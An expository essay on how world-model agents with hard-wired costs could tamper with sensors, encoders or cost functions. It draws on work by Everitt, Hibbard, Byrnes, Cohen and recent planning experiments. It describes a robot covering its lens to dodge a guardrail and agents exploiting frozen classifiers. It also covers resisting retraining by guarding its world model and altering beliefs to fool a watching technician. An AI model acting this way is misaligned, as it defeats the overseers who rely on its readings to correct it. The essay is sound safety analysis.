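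Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments", reserving "theorems" and "proofs" for something more rigorous. Hibbard likewise says the arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". The largest gap is probably in P, because Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to believe in the box as strongly as the argument requires. An agent that exploits what it already knows might never collect the evidence for that belief.

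### A proof and what it assumes

Africa and Ting do give a proof, for an agent that computes its cost from observations and can't see the true state. With the sign reversed, and costs again between 0 and 1, they assume that:

- a tampering action w gives an expected recorded cost of 0, whatever state the world is in;
- every task-focused action (one that works only through the state) gives an expected recorded cost of at least some m greater than 0;
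- w is available in every state.

Write Q(s, a) for the lowest total cost the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. A discount factor γ (gamma), at least 0 and below 1, makes later costs count for less. An agent that chooses w at every step records a cost of 0 for ever. No cost can be lower than 0, so the lowest possible total from any state is 0. Therefore

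Q(s, w) = 0 + γ × 0 = 0

Q(s, a) ≥ m + γ × 0 = m, for every task-focused action a

The gap is at least m in every state, and an optimal agent never takes a task-focused action. This holds for any γ, so it covers an agent that looks only one step ahead as well as one that plans for years.

The proof is short because its assumptions are strong. It assumes a tampering action that is always available and always gives the best reading, which makes tampering about as attractive as it could be. This action can have no cost of its own, since that would appear in the recorded cost. The proof also assumes that honest work always falls short of the best reading, which is false for a cleaning robot in a spotless room. The corridor robot does not meet these conditions, because covering its camera costs 1 + b.

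Tampering can still be the better plan when the assumptions fail, as it is in the corridor with b below 3. Part of the lemma also holds if w records a cost of k at every step instead of 0, and no other way of tampering records a lower cost. As long as k is less than m, no policy can average less than k per step, and a task-focused action still costs at least m − k more than w. The lemma then becomes a repeated version of premise 3. The availability assumption is harder to relax. If tampering now might disable the robot, or bring a technician who takes its arm off, the agent has to weigh the low reading against everything that could follow.

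The language models that Africa and Ting trained on self-assigned grades fit the assumptions closely, since they could give any answer the top grade at any time, and they did inflate their grades. A robot with a roll of tape fits them much less closely. For robots, the lemma is less informative than the corridor table, which shows the costs.

### From the cheapest plan to actual behaviour

The delusion box and the lemma both assume that the system is able to tamper with its sensors. A robot without an arm, for example, may have a strong incentive to cover its lens but be unable to do so. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the reinforcement learning agents of the time were mostly incapable of serious tampering, and that the incentives they describe matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them.

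The arguments also don't show how an agent would discover the plan. It might infer it from a good model of cameras, or find it by accident. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether discovery would require advanced causal reasoning, and quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that competence often comes before comprehension. The forum post *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* describes a hypothetical agent that discovers the plan gradually. The agent has a fixed, trained scorer for human happiness and finds that films of happy people lower its cost. It starts making its own films, and learns by experimenting with the editing software that certain odd textures lower the cost even further. The post also cautions that an agent would not necessarily pursue every situation that its cost module scores well, just as a person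 can know that heroin is pleasant and not seek it out.

Some evidence comes from a milder case, in which trained controllers avoided observing damage without tampering with a sensor. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, simulated a vehicle that starts in a hot area and must leave before it overheats. In the ordinary camera image, burn marks appear only after the vehicle has left. They trained a safety controller in a world model learned from these images. The controller learned to stop and stay in the hot area, where the vehicle kept heating up but the camera would never show the damage. With an infrared camera added, the controller drove straight out.

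A similar failure occurred on a real robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The safety controller was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With only an ordinary camera, it left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials. In one recorded example, its world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. When the controller also had infrared images, it lifted the pan every time.

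These controllers fit premises 1 and 4 well, since they used a learned forecast of what the camera would show in place of the temperature. They did not need premise 2, because the hot area and the hotplate already hid the heat. Kim and colleagues also trained a third world model for the arm. This model received only ordinary images but had to predict the infrared ones during training. The controller built on it had no more information at run time than the one that failed, but it lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

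## What a hard-wired cost protects and what it leaves open

LeCun wrote in 2022 that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent "behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He doesn't explain what would collapse, but if training could adjust the intrinsic cost to make it lower, the cost could become a function that returns zero for every state, and the agent would then have no reason to do anything. A slow drift could be worse, because the agent would stay active while pursuing something nobody had chosen.

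Hard-wiring prevents both, and it also blocks cost-function tampering if the agent can't write to the program. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer, learns to write its own, and uses one to replace its cost function with one that always gives the best score. The agent can't do this if its hardware accepts no updates. The configurator needs similar protection, since it could disable a guardrail by setting the guardrail's weight to zero.

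Hard-wiring the intrinsic cost, IC(s), fixes the function but not its input, the encoded state s. The agent can still change its sensor readings, as the corridor robot does when it covers its camera. The encoder can also change, and the planner can search for states that the fixed function scores wrongly.

### An encoder that keeps learning

Suppose a robot is 90% confident that the floor is clean. Everitt and colleagues note that one learned model may encode this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the hard-wired cost is ten times the second number, the cost is 1 under the first encoding and 9 under the second, though neither the floor nor the robot's confidence has changed. Under the second encoding, the cost is lowest when the robot is certain that the floor is dirty, so the planner would try to make the floor dirty. Everitt and colleagues describe this as a problem for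 costs computed from beliefs, but it affects any frozen function that takes a learned representation as input.

Training the encoder to make good predictions doesn't prevent this. If the encoder swaps the two numbers everywhere and the world model swaps them too, every prediction error stays the same size. A network that learns in small steps is unlikely to swap them suddenly, but gradual shifts could have the same result.

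The encoded variables keep changing as the agent learns, while the intrinsic cost stays fixed. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised this problem in the comments on his 2023 forum post, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, writing that he was "confused about how this is supposed to work". A commenter replied that immutability is a matter of degree. The world model could learn so slowly that it would be practically fixed within one version of the agent, and engineers could revise it together with the intrinsic cost between versions. That would probably work, but an agent that hardly learns in use would lack much of what LeCun wants from the design.

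Current systems mostly avoid the problem by freezing the encoder or adding the cost after training. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, including LeCun, use a fixed, pretrained encoder and train only the world model. Joint-embedding world models, such as LeCun's design, predict encoded states rather than images. According to *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), engineers have written the planning cost by hand after training in every such model deployed so far. The cost then fits the encoder as long as the encoder doesn't change.

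### A cost that trains the encoder

Drift that comes from prediction training does not systematically lower the cost. It would tend to do so if the cost also helped train the encoder, which the 2022 paper seems to allow. LeCun writes that the gradient of the cost can flow back through the world model, the actor and perception "for planning, reasoning, and learning". The gradient measures how a small change in each adjustable number would change the cost. The system uses it to adjust actions during planning, and would use it to adjust the networks themselves during learning.

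A very simple encoder shows what could go wrong. Let the encoder be a matrix V, so that s = Vx, and let the intrinsic cost be a weighted sum of the encoded numbers, IC = w·s, with hard-wired weights w. The gradient of IC with respect to V is w xᵀ, the matrix of products of the entries of w and x. One learning step of size η (eta) then gives

V′ = V − η w xᵀ

s′ = V′x = s − η |x|² w

IC′ = w·s′ = IC − η |w|² |x|²

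The cost falls by η |w|² |x|², which is positive unless w or x is zero. Yet the observation x, the weights w and the world have not changed.

The cleaning robot has 6 units of dirt and a battery shortfall of 5. If V starts by passing these numbers through unchanged and both weights are 1, the cost is 11. With η at 0.01, each step lowers the cost by 0.01 × 2 × 61 = 1.22. After nine steps the cost is 0.02, though the robot has neither cleaned nor charged. Each step also lowers the cost of any other input x* by η |w|² (x·x*), which is positive whenever x* broadly resembles x.

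The agent does not have to plan any of this, or even move. The corridor robot had to weigh the risk of driving blind, but here the training rule corrupts the encoder and nothing counteracts this.

LeCun probably didn't intend to train perception this way, since the paper's main proposal is to train the encoder and world model by self-supervised prediction. The remedy is to train the encoder on prediction error alone. During planning, the gradient of the cost can still pass through the world model to the actions, but the system must not use it to update the encoder or the world model, because a world model trained to lower the cost would learn to forecast low-cost futures. The robot's recorded cost then has no systematic tendency to fall until the robot cleans or charges.

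Prediction error also has a degenerate solution, in which the encoder turns every image into the same state and prediction becomes trivial. Designers therefore add a training term that keeps the states spread out. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports that an encoder trained with such a term can avoid this collapse and still omit physical information that planning requires, which the paper calls "physical representation laziness". No guardrail can respond to a variable that the encoder has left out. Additional training on physical quantities improved the encoder, the predictions and the success of plans. Since those quantities are not the agent's cost, this training does not bring back the problem with the gradient.

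### Searching for mistakes in a frozen classifier

Even if the encoder is fixed and nobody trains it on the cost, some terms of the intrinsic cost will be hard to write. Nobody can write out a formula for joy in nearby humans, so engineers would presumably train a network to recognise it and then freeze the network.

Byrnes guesses that the robot would first flail around at random while its camera records. People would then rate the video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy and whether a human is in pain. A network would learn to predict a weighted average of these ratings, and engineers would install it permanently in the intrinsic cost module. What the agent perceives after that may differ from the rated frames, and the agent's own choices help determine how.

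The film-making agent described earlier discovers that odd textures lower its cost. These textures are adversarial examples, inputs that someone has tuned until a network gives a badly wrong answer. Engineers can retrain an ordinary classifier on the images that fooled it, but a frozen classifier keeps its mistakes, so the agent can repeatedly exploit any it finds. Byrnes adds that the agent may notice that humans might want to turn it off.

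Another of Byrnes's examples doesn't depend on the classifier making a mistake. An agent straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin until they praise it for continuing the drip. The classifier could rate their joy and praise just as the human raters would have and still output a very low cost. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because the questions themselves are inadequate.

The first commenter on the post objected that the intrinsic cost does not take raw sensory data as input. This is consistent with LeCun's paper and weakens the film example, because an encoder that discards unpredictable detail might discard the odd textures before they reached the classifier. The protection is only partial, since the encoder is also a network and the right texture might fool it too.

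Byrnes accepted that the problem might become less severe, but thought labelling could become much harder. The encoded state may include information about how the agent is representing a scene as well as about the scene. If someone is physically comfortable but distressed, Byrnes would want the cost to be low when the agent is attending to the comfort and high when it is attending to the distress. A human rater sees only a long list of numbers and can't tell which of the two the agent is attending to. Another commenter suggested training a simple classifier on the encoded states of a modest number of labelled videos. Byrnes regarded that as standard practice and said the hard problems were elsewhere.

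Labelled videos also cover only states from real images, while a planner mostly scores states the world model has imagined. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compared a learned planning cost's errors on the two kinds of state. On one released world model, a cost trained on real states had an average error of 10.37 frames on real states and 18.04 on imagined ones, a rise of 74%. On another world model, which predicted more accurately, the rise was only 3%. Training the cost on both kinds of state reduced the 74% rise to 11%. Engineers can do this before they freeze the cost, but the imagined states may change again if the world model keeps learning.

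### Mistakes in the world model

A plan can also look good because the world model mispredicts its outcome. To tell this apart from a mistake in the cost, one can carry out the plan, encode what the camera then shows, and compare the cost of that encoding with the cost of the predicted state. *PhyLatent* (2026) makes this comparison using a simulator.

| Source of the mistake | Cost of the predicted state | Cost of the encoded real outcome | Intended cost |
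|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Low | High | High |
| Encoder or cost function | Low | Low | High |

In the first row, the agent's recorded cost rises as soon as it sees the result, and the world model can learn from the error. In the second row, the recorded cost stays low, as it does when the lens is covered, so the agent has a reason to repeat the plan. Only the second kind of mistake gives it a lasting incentive to manipulate the perceptions from which its cost is computed. But a world-model error can still lead the agent to violate a guardrail, and learning from the error afterwards doesn't help the person the robot has hit.

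Search makes both kinds of mistake matter more. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true cost of 10, and the forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest forecast will be about 6.8 on average. With a million plans it will be about 5.1, though no plan is better than the rest. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves a related point, that underestimating the chosen plan's cost makes the result worse, while overestimating it does not.

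Several groups have measured how planners exploit such errors in learned state spaces. Agrawal and colleagues gave planners 50 unseen problems in PointMaze, a simulated maze, where the cost was the distance between the encoded final state and the encoded goal. A gradient-based planner steadily lowered the cost its world model predicted, but its plans did not lower the true distance in the simulator. The cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best, and samples again near them, showed almost no such gap.

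That reassuring result doesn't hold for every task. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested the cross-entropy method on Wall, a task in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. They carried out the planner's current plan after every round of search. The share of successful plans peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. By round 30, the planner was failing 52% of the problems it had solved at some point. On PointMaze, with the same family of world model, it still solved every problem it had solved earlier, which agrees with Agrawal and colleagues' result.

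Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. On the Wall task, the world model's predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones about as well as chance. Restricting actions to the range in the training data reduced the losses on Wall to 37%, but made no difference on a task with a cube, where the bad plans mostly combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

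Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, found a similar pattern when a gradient planner steered a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. They measured how far from the current subgoal the robot really ended up:

| Gradient steps | 0 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error after execution | 25.3 | 23.0 | 22.8 | 23.4 |

The predicted error fell throughout, while the gap between the predicted and true errors grew from 8.6 to 16.7. The world model identified the best of eight heavily optimised plans 12% of the time, no better than chance. With eight plans from a generator trained on recorded behaviour, it identified the best one 22% of the time. Choosing among 100 such plans with no gradient steps gave a true error of 20.2. This suggests that a world model can be useful for choosing among ordinary plans even where it works poorly for guiding a long search.

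Not every planner shows the problem. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task that requires swinging a two-jointed pendulum upright. The paper suggests that short forecasts and replanning at every step probably help. Replanning lets an agent recover from a bad first plan unless that plan has already caused something irreversible, such as a collision.

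Better predictions don't remove mistakes in the cost. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) found that a planner with a perfect predictor still failed on 16 pairs of start and goal, because the plain distance between encoded states was a poor guide. With an ordinary learned predictor, the planner solved 11 of those 16, so the predictor's errors happened to compensate for a bad cost. In other tests, the world model seems to cause more of the failures. In *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026), the estimated cost rose sharply in 35 of one model's 52 failures on a cube task once the model received the real outcome.

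These experiments show that planners find errors in learned models without anyone intending it, and that a longer search can make the result worse. A guardrail cost computed from the same predicted states would be exposed to the same errors. However, the planners were trying to reach goals, and none of the experiments tested a guardrail cost or gave an agent a way to tamper with its sensors.

### Ordinary engineering and animal drives

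LeCun sees such faults as engineering problems. In October 2026 he told a forum in Seoul that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risks of AI agents, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. On this view, engineers will improve guardrails as they have improved other safety equipment, by finding each failure, working out its cause and fixing it.

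The planning experiments support this view. Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to faulty training data, in which the stored positions moved only half as far as the images showed. The planner had exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. They used a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions didn't match. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without changing the world model, and added 0.2% to planning time. Agrawal and colleagues retrained their world model on small disturbances chosen to make its predictions as bad as possible. The gradient planner then matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time.

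Both repairs deal with wrong forecasts and need only recordings of actions and the images that followed as training data. Such recordings don't show whether a frozen classifier has wrongly labeled a film as human joy, so someone outside the agent has to notice the error. LeCun's paper also rules out external modifications, so a better guardrail would have to wait for the next version of the agent. If engineers keep a way to change the guardrail in the current version, they have to stop the agent from using it.

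LeCun also argues from biology. In an August 2025 LinkedIn post, quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*, he called hard-wired objectives and guardrails "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals and humans". Hunger and pain guide animals whose brains keep learning throughout life, and most of these animals eat when they need food and avoid injury. So fixed drives can evidently work alongside a changing representation of the world.

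Byrnes accepts that because humans are sometimes kind, it is probably possible in principle to build a brain-like AI that is kind, but he does not consider the argument strong. Nobody yet knows how the brain produces the drives behind kindness, and he cannot rule out that they depend on growing up with a human body in a human community. Animals can also satisfy a drive without meeting the need behind it, as people do with artificial sweeteners. Few such shortcuts existed for most of evolutionary history, but an agent that can invent new technology would have many more.

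Some hard-wired costs depend on the encoder more than others. A cost for low battery charge can use a meter reading directly, so changes in the encoder don't affect the current reading, although the planner still has to forecast later ones. LeCun, quoted in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*, also proposes simple rules such as not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife. A robot can follow this rule only if its encoder recognises people and knives. Empathy, which LeCun considers one of the two essential guardrails along with submission to humans, depends on the encoder far more.

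## Costs computed from beliefs instead of current observations

A cost that depends on the current image falls when a person disappears from the image, whether the person has walked away or the robot has covered its lens. In 2012 Hibbard proposed computing the cost from the agent's model of the world instead. In his example, he can't see his dogs but believes they are resting in the kitchen, and because he cares about their happiness, he judges that things are going reasonably well. A film on television wouldn't change that judgement, because he knows films are make-believe and doesn't use them to update his model of the real world.

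The proposal has two steps. The agent first infers a model m of its environment from its history h, which contains its past actions as well as its observations. It then considers every sequence z of hidden states that could lie behind that history, and averages their costs:

C(h) = the sum, over every z, of P(z | h, m) × c(h, z)

Here c(h, z) is the cost if z is what really happened, and P(z | h, m) is the probability the model assigns to z. The history has to include the agent's actions. For example, a black image after the command "cover the lens" is no evidence that a corridor is empty, but the model can account for this only if the command is one of its inputs.

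Let q be the probability the robot assigns to a person being in its way in the corridor. Its guardrail cost is 20q, so covering the camera costs 20q + 1 + b. As with the planner that averages over several futures, covering the camera beats the detour only if q is below 0.15 when b is 0, or below 0.05 when b is 2. The robot has just seen the person, so q starts close to 1.

The size of the penalty also matters when the cost is computed from beliefs. If b is 0, raising the penalty from 20 to 2,000 lowers the threshold for q from 0.15 to 0.0015. The same increase made no difference to a robot that computed its cost from the image.

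Hibbard tests the idea in two toy worlds, each with a delusion box that lets the agent write its own observations. In the simpler one, the agent can see a switch that takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent guesses the switch's next value, and, with the sign reversed, each wrong guess has a cost of 1. An agent that watches the switch is certain of three guesses in four and has an even chance on the other, so its average cost is 0.125 per step. If it uses the box, it loses track of the switch and its average cost is 0.5. If the cost were computed by comparing the guess with the observation instead of the inferred value of the switch, the agent could reduce its cost to zero by making the box display whatever it had guessed.

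Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof. In his view, the general reason behind them is that agents with such costs need accurate estimates of the state of the world, so they have to keep observing it. That holds for a guessing game but not for a guardrail cost of 20q, because greater certainty alone doesn't lower the robot's cost. Hibbard also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe.

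### Costs that depend on the whole history

Everitt and colleagues analyse Hibbard's proposal alongside a simpler one, in which the cost function takes the full record of observations and actions as input. Suppose some deterministic policy, a fixed rule that gives an action for every history, reliably performs the task. A cost function with the full record can penalise any departure from that policy. So a cost function that avoids sensor tampering exists whenever such a policy does (Claim 7). In the gridworld with fake diamonds, such a function would penalise the agent for doing anything except moving up once, pushing the real diamond right into the goal area and staying there.

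This isn't much use in practice, because anyone who could write that cost function could more easily program the policy directly. Designers want a function that identifies when a task is finished and lets the agent find a good way to finish it. They could try a partial version, such as adding a cost of 20 whenever the image goes dark just after a person was in view. That would penalise covering the lens, but it would also penalise the robot for a power cut and miss a robot that drives past the person backwards.

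A history-based cost also can't deter cost-function tampering in general, because once the agent has installed a new cost function, the old one no longer determines the agent's costs.

### Costs that depend on the belief state

A belief state B is a summary of the history that keeps whatever helps the agent predict future observations. Formally,

P(future observations | full history, plan) = P(future observations | B, plan)

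In Everitt and colleagues' version of Hibbard's proposal, the cost function takes the agent's belief state, B, as its input. B might be a list of probabilities for hidden states, or the internal state of a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. Since B contains no more information than the history, a history-based cost could capture any task that a belief-based one can. But B is shorter and contains everything the agent uses to plan.

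The causal path that made sensor tampering attractive is still there, with one more step:

A₁ → θ₂ → O₂ → B₂ → C₂

The robot's action can still change how its observations relate to the world, and those observations still affect its beliefs, so the diagram can't show that the incentive has gone. The robot is protected because its belief about the person barely changes when it knows why the image went dark. The arrows in the diagram don't represent this fact about the model.

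### Whether the agent protects its world model

When costs are computed from beliefs, the world model that produces those beliefs also becomes a possible target for tampering. If engineers retrain a cleaning robot and its new world model swaps the numbers that represent clean and dirty floors, an unchanged cost function will lead the robot to pursue dirty floors.

An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent it. Its action today affects its world model tomorrow, which affects its action tomorrow and therefore the cost as today's model would compute it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its model if its cost function is fixed (Claim 8). The robot might avoid the docking station where the retraining happens. It would have less reason to if the engineers updated the cost function to match the new model.

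Preserving the model can be harmful because the model may be wrong. Hibbard (2015) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that errors in the model become errors in the cost. An agent that mistook a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. Designers therefore want the model to improve with experience. But the agent might calculate that removing these updates would better serve its current, faulty cost function. If it removed them, the faults would become permanent.

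An agent can instead ignore future changes to its model. It plans as though its present model will choose all its later actions, and it doesn't expect to learn anything from later models. For each possible policy, it uses the present model to forecast its belief states, adds up their costs under the present cost function, and picks the policy with the lowest total. Later models don't enter the calculation, so the agent has no instrumental goal to influence them (Claim 9). LeCun's planner seems to work this way, because it scores a whole sequence of imagined actions with its present world model and costs.

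Such an agent won't resist retraining, but it won't guard its model against accidental damage either. It may also undo its own work after an update. Everitt and colleagues write that, for the cost function, the choice between the two kinds of agent depends on whether protecting it from accidents matters more than letting users change it. The same trade-off probably applies to the world model.

Both claims assume that the world model is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If a technician watches a display of the robot's beliefs and stops the robot whenever the display shows a person, the beliefs also affect the world through the technician. The robot could then have a reason to alter its model so that the display never shows a person.

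### Beliefs about the world or about the next encoding

All this assumes that the belief state includes the person behind the covered lens. By definition, it only has to include what helps predict future observations. Everitt and colleagues note that training a model on such predictions encourages it to represent progress on a task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. If the cover never comes off and the robot has no other sensor, the images will be black whether or not anyone is there, so the belief state doesn't have to include the person.

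LeCun's design makes the problem worse because its world model predicts encodings, and Dawid and LeCun explain that the encoders can drop details to make prediction easier. Whether someone is standing behind a covered lens is hard to predict, so the encoder might drop that detail.

The simplest encoder has no memory and computes the state s = Enc(x) from the current image x alone. Every black image then gives the same state, and a world model that predicts this state is correct. No cost function of that state can assign 20 to an occupied corridor and 0 to an empty one when the image is black in both cases. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner of this form, which encodes the current image, predicts forward from it, and scores the final predicted state. Applying Hibbard's proposal to such an encoding would achieve nothing, because the "belief" is only a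 re-encoding of the latest observation.

An encoder with memory would also take in its own previous state and the last action:

s[t] = Enc(x[t], s[t−1], a[t−1])

The encoder can keep a person in its state after the image goes dark, and a world model that predicts this will be right. But the encoder could also drop the person immediately, and the world model could predict that equally well. Because the system predicts its own encodings, it isn't penalized for forgetting something until that thing reappears.

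Training a model to predict favours memory when hidden things reappear. A model that keeps track of a person walking behind a pillar can predict that they will come out on the other side. If the person is hidden for 20 frames and training checks predictions only one step ahead, memory may improve just one prediction, so training on longer forecasts favours memory more strongly. Other sensors also help, since a microphone or a bumper can detect a person the camera can't see.

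To learn about covered lenses, the robot needs experience of covers coming off. Hibbard's other toy world illustrates this with an agent that sees two on-off variables run through a seven-step cycle, with occasional random breaks. Two such variables have only four combinations, so the cycle must also depend on something hidden. When the agent uses the delusion box for a few steps and then stops, it usually finds that the cycle has continued in the meantime. The shortest explanation is a world with a third variable that keeps running while the box is on. The agent can learn this because it first has a long training period in which it turns the box on and off. The gridworld with fake diamonds gives a similar opportunity, because a fifth fake clears the agent's view.

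*Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* provides some experimental evidence from agents that received only infrequent observations while training on tasks such as swinging up a pole on a cart. The training rewarded performance, not prediction, yet the agents developed an internal model of what happened between observations. This model covered only what mattered for the task. A delivery robot trained in the same way might keep track of walls and doors but lose track of people, unless people had affected its success in training.

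### A memory that leaks

LeCun proposes a memory for the state of the world. When someone carries a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, the system should update its entries for the bottle and the two rooms and leave everything else unchanged. *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* describes a network with this kind of memory, which updates several memory locations as it reads a text. A corridor robot with a memory entry for a person could leave that entry unchanged when its lens goes dark.

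Whether it does so depends on what the world model has learned to write. LeCun suggests that the rule for updating an entry could be as simple as

new value = c × r + (1 − c) × old value

where r is the incoming value and c measures how well it matches the entry. Suppose the entry for "person in the corridor" starts at 1, and each dark image weakly writes a 0 to it, with c at 0.1. After n images the value is 0.9 to the power n, which falls below 0.15 at the nineteenth image. If the cost function treats this value as q, and waiting is cheap, the robot can cover its lens, wait for 19 images and drive on. Some decay is correct, because people do leave corridors. The robot gains from covering its lens when the value falls faster than people really leave.

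The cost must also be computed from this memory. In LeCun's paper, the world model fills in what perception has missed, but the intrinsic cost takes the current state from the perception module. To get the benefit of Hibbard's proposal, engineers would have to use the completed state as the cost's input instead.

### Covering the lens before seeing anyone

Even an agent with perfect memory can remember only what it has observed. Everitt and colleagues make it a condition for success that the agent's history contain enough information to work out the facts that matter. Otherwise, the belief state won't contain that information either. So a robot might cover its lens before it turns into the corridor, when it has no memory of seeing anybody there.

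What happens then depends on what it believes about corridors it hasn't seen. A robot that keeps its lens clear can take the detour only when someone is there. With b at 0, the expected recorded costs are:

| Share of corridors with a person | Look, and detour if necessary | Cover early, with q equal to that share | Cover early, with a dark image encoded as an empty corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 3 | 1 |
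| 50% | 2 | 11 | 1 |

Covering the lens is never worthwhile if the robot uses the true share of occupied corridors as the probability that an unseen corridor is occupied. If it instead assumes that unseen corridors are empty, covering the lens becomes worthwhile once more than a quarter of corridors are occupied. The model therefore needs a sensible default for places it hasn't observed as well as memory, and it can get that default only from unmanipulated observations of other corridors or from its designers.

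### Avoiding bad news

Under Hibbard's formula, a robot also can't lower its expected cost by avoiding evidence that might turn out to be bad. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that someone is in the corridor. If it looks, q will go to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 with probability 0.7, so on average q stays at 0.3. The guardrail cost is proportional to q, so looking doesn't change its expected value either, and it lets the robot take the detour when it needs to.

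*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses the same kind of average for an agent that tracks its progress through a task with unreliable detectors. The agent keeps a probability for each stage of the task, and its reward is averaged over the possible moves between stages. Under one of the paper's assumptions, this reward depends only on changes in the agent's belief about the final stages. If the agent's model is correct, new evidence won't raise that belief on average, but a detector fault that the model doesn't allow for could.

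The argument fails if the cost isn't proportional to the probability. Engineers might prefer a guardrail that applies only when q is at least 0.5, so that a low probability doesn't stop the robot. A robot with q = 0.3 then incurs no cost if it drives on without looking. If it looks, it has a 30% chance of having to take the detour, for an expected cost of 1.2. It can avoid that expected cost by turning its camera away, without covering anything.

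If the probability that someone is there were 60%, the robot would have to act to trigger the guardrail less often, and it could do so by blurring its lens. Suppose the blurred camera misses a person slightly less than two times in three and never shows a person who isn't there. About 80% of looks will then show nobody, and each of these leaves q just below 0.5. The guardrail applies after about 20% of looks instead of 60%, which cuts the expected cost of detours from 2.4 to about 0.8. In roughly half of the cases where the robot drives on, someone is there. The robot has tampered with its sensor even though its beliefs are correct throughout.

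Everitt and colleagues suggest giving a good score only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task. In the corridor, driving on would have a cost of 20 unless q was below, say, 0.01, so the robot would have a reason to look when it was unsure. But this incentive could become too strong. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent that learns what its users want might forcefully interrogate someone to find out more. Similarly, a robot that has to be sure a corridor is empty might start opening people's doors.

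### Reading the belief correctly

The other condition for success is that the cost function must interpret the belief state correctly. Otherwise, the agent may be able to lower its cost by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. An agent of the kind in Claim 9 has no instrumental goal to change its world model. Everitt and colleagues argue that this keeps the relation between states and beliefs stable enough to be interpretable, at least in principle. Ordinary retraining can still change that relation, as the example of the swapped numbers shows.

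Designers also have to find the part of the belief state that represents what they care about. In Hibbard's scheme, they write a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and an algorithm looks for a matching structure in the learned model. It may find no match or several. In a corridor robot's belief state, one number might represent whether a person is in view and another whether a person is in the corridor. The two rise and fall together as long as the lens is clear and nothing blocks the view, so designers can't tell from labelled images taken under those conditions which number the cost function uses.

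If the cost is computed from the first number, it falls to zero when the robot covers its lens, while the second number stays close to 1. The robot still knows the person is there and can steer accordingly, so b will be smaller than for a robot that has lost track of the person. Its situation is then much like that of the robot with a separate camera for its guardrail.

Engineers could tell the two numbers apart using recordings in which a person is present but out of view, if a second camera or a human witness confirms the person's presence. Extracting all the information a network holds is harder. A planner may also find belief states that no recording covers. Tian and colleagues describe earlier work by Boney and colleagues, who dealt with a similar problem by penalising plans that didn't resemble recorded behaviour. This penalty might keep a robot away from bizarre belief states, but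 it would be less effective against a covered lens if the recordings already contained many dark images.

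## Whether a trained agent comes to care about the reading or the world

Engineers may struggle to tell whether a guardrail cost tracks a person in the corridor or only a person in view. An agent that has to learn from experience what lowers its cost faces the same ambiguity. If nothing has ever interfered with its sensors, it can't tell from what it has seen whether its cost follows the state of the world or the sensor reading. An agent cares about the reading, rather than the world, if it would choose a low reading over a good outcome when it can't have both.

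### A box, a camera and a piece of paper

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent would test these hypotheses and then take control of the reading. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the argument using a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number accurately measures how good the world is or, with the sign reversed, how bad. A camera films the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its cost.

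The box is magic so that a badly chosen measure can't explain the outcome. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" for this problem because it suggests that a more careful specification would avoid it. Here the specification is perfect, but the number still passes through a physical channel that the agent can interfere with.

Cohen calls the hypothesis that the cost equals the number on the box the distal model, and the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera sees the proximal model. (Distal means far from the agent's computations, and proximal means near.) Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after the agent has seen some data:

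P(proximal | data) / P(distal | data) = [P(proximal) / P(distal)] × [P(data | proximal) / P(data | distal)]

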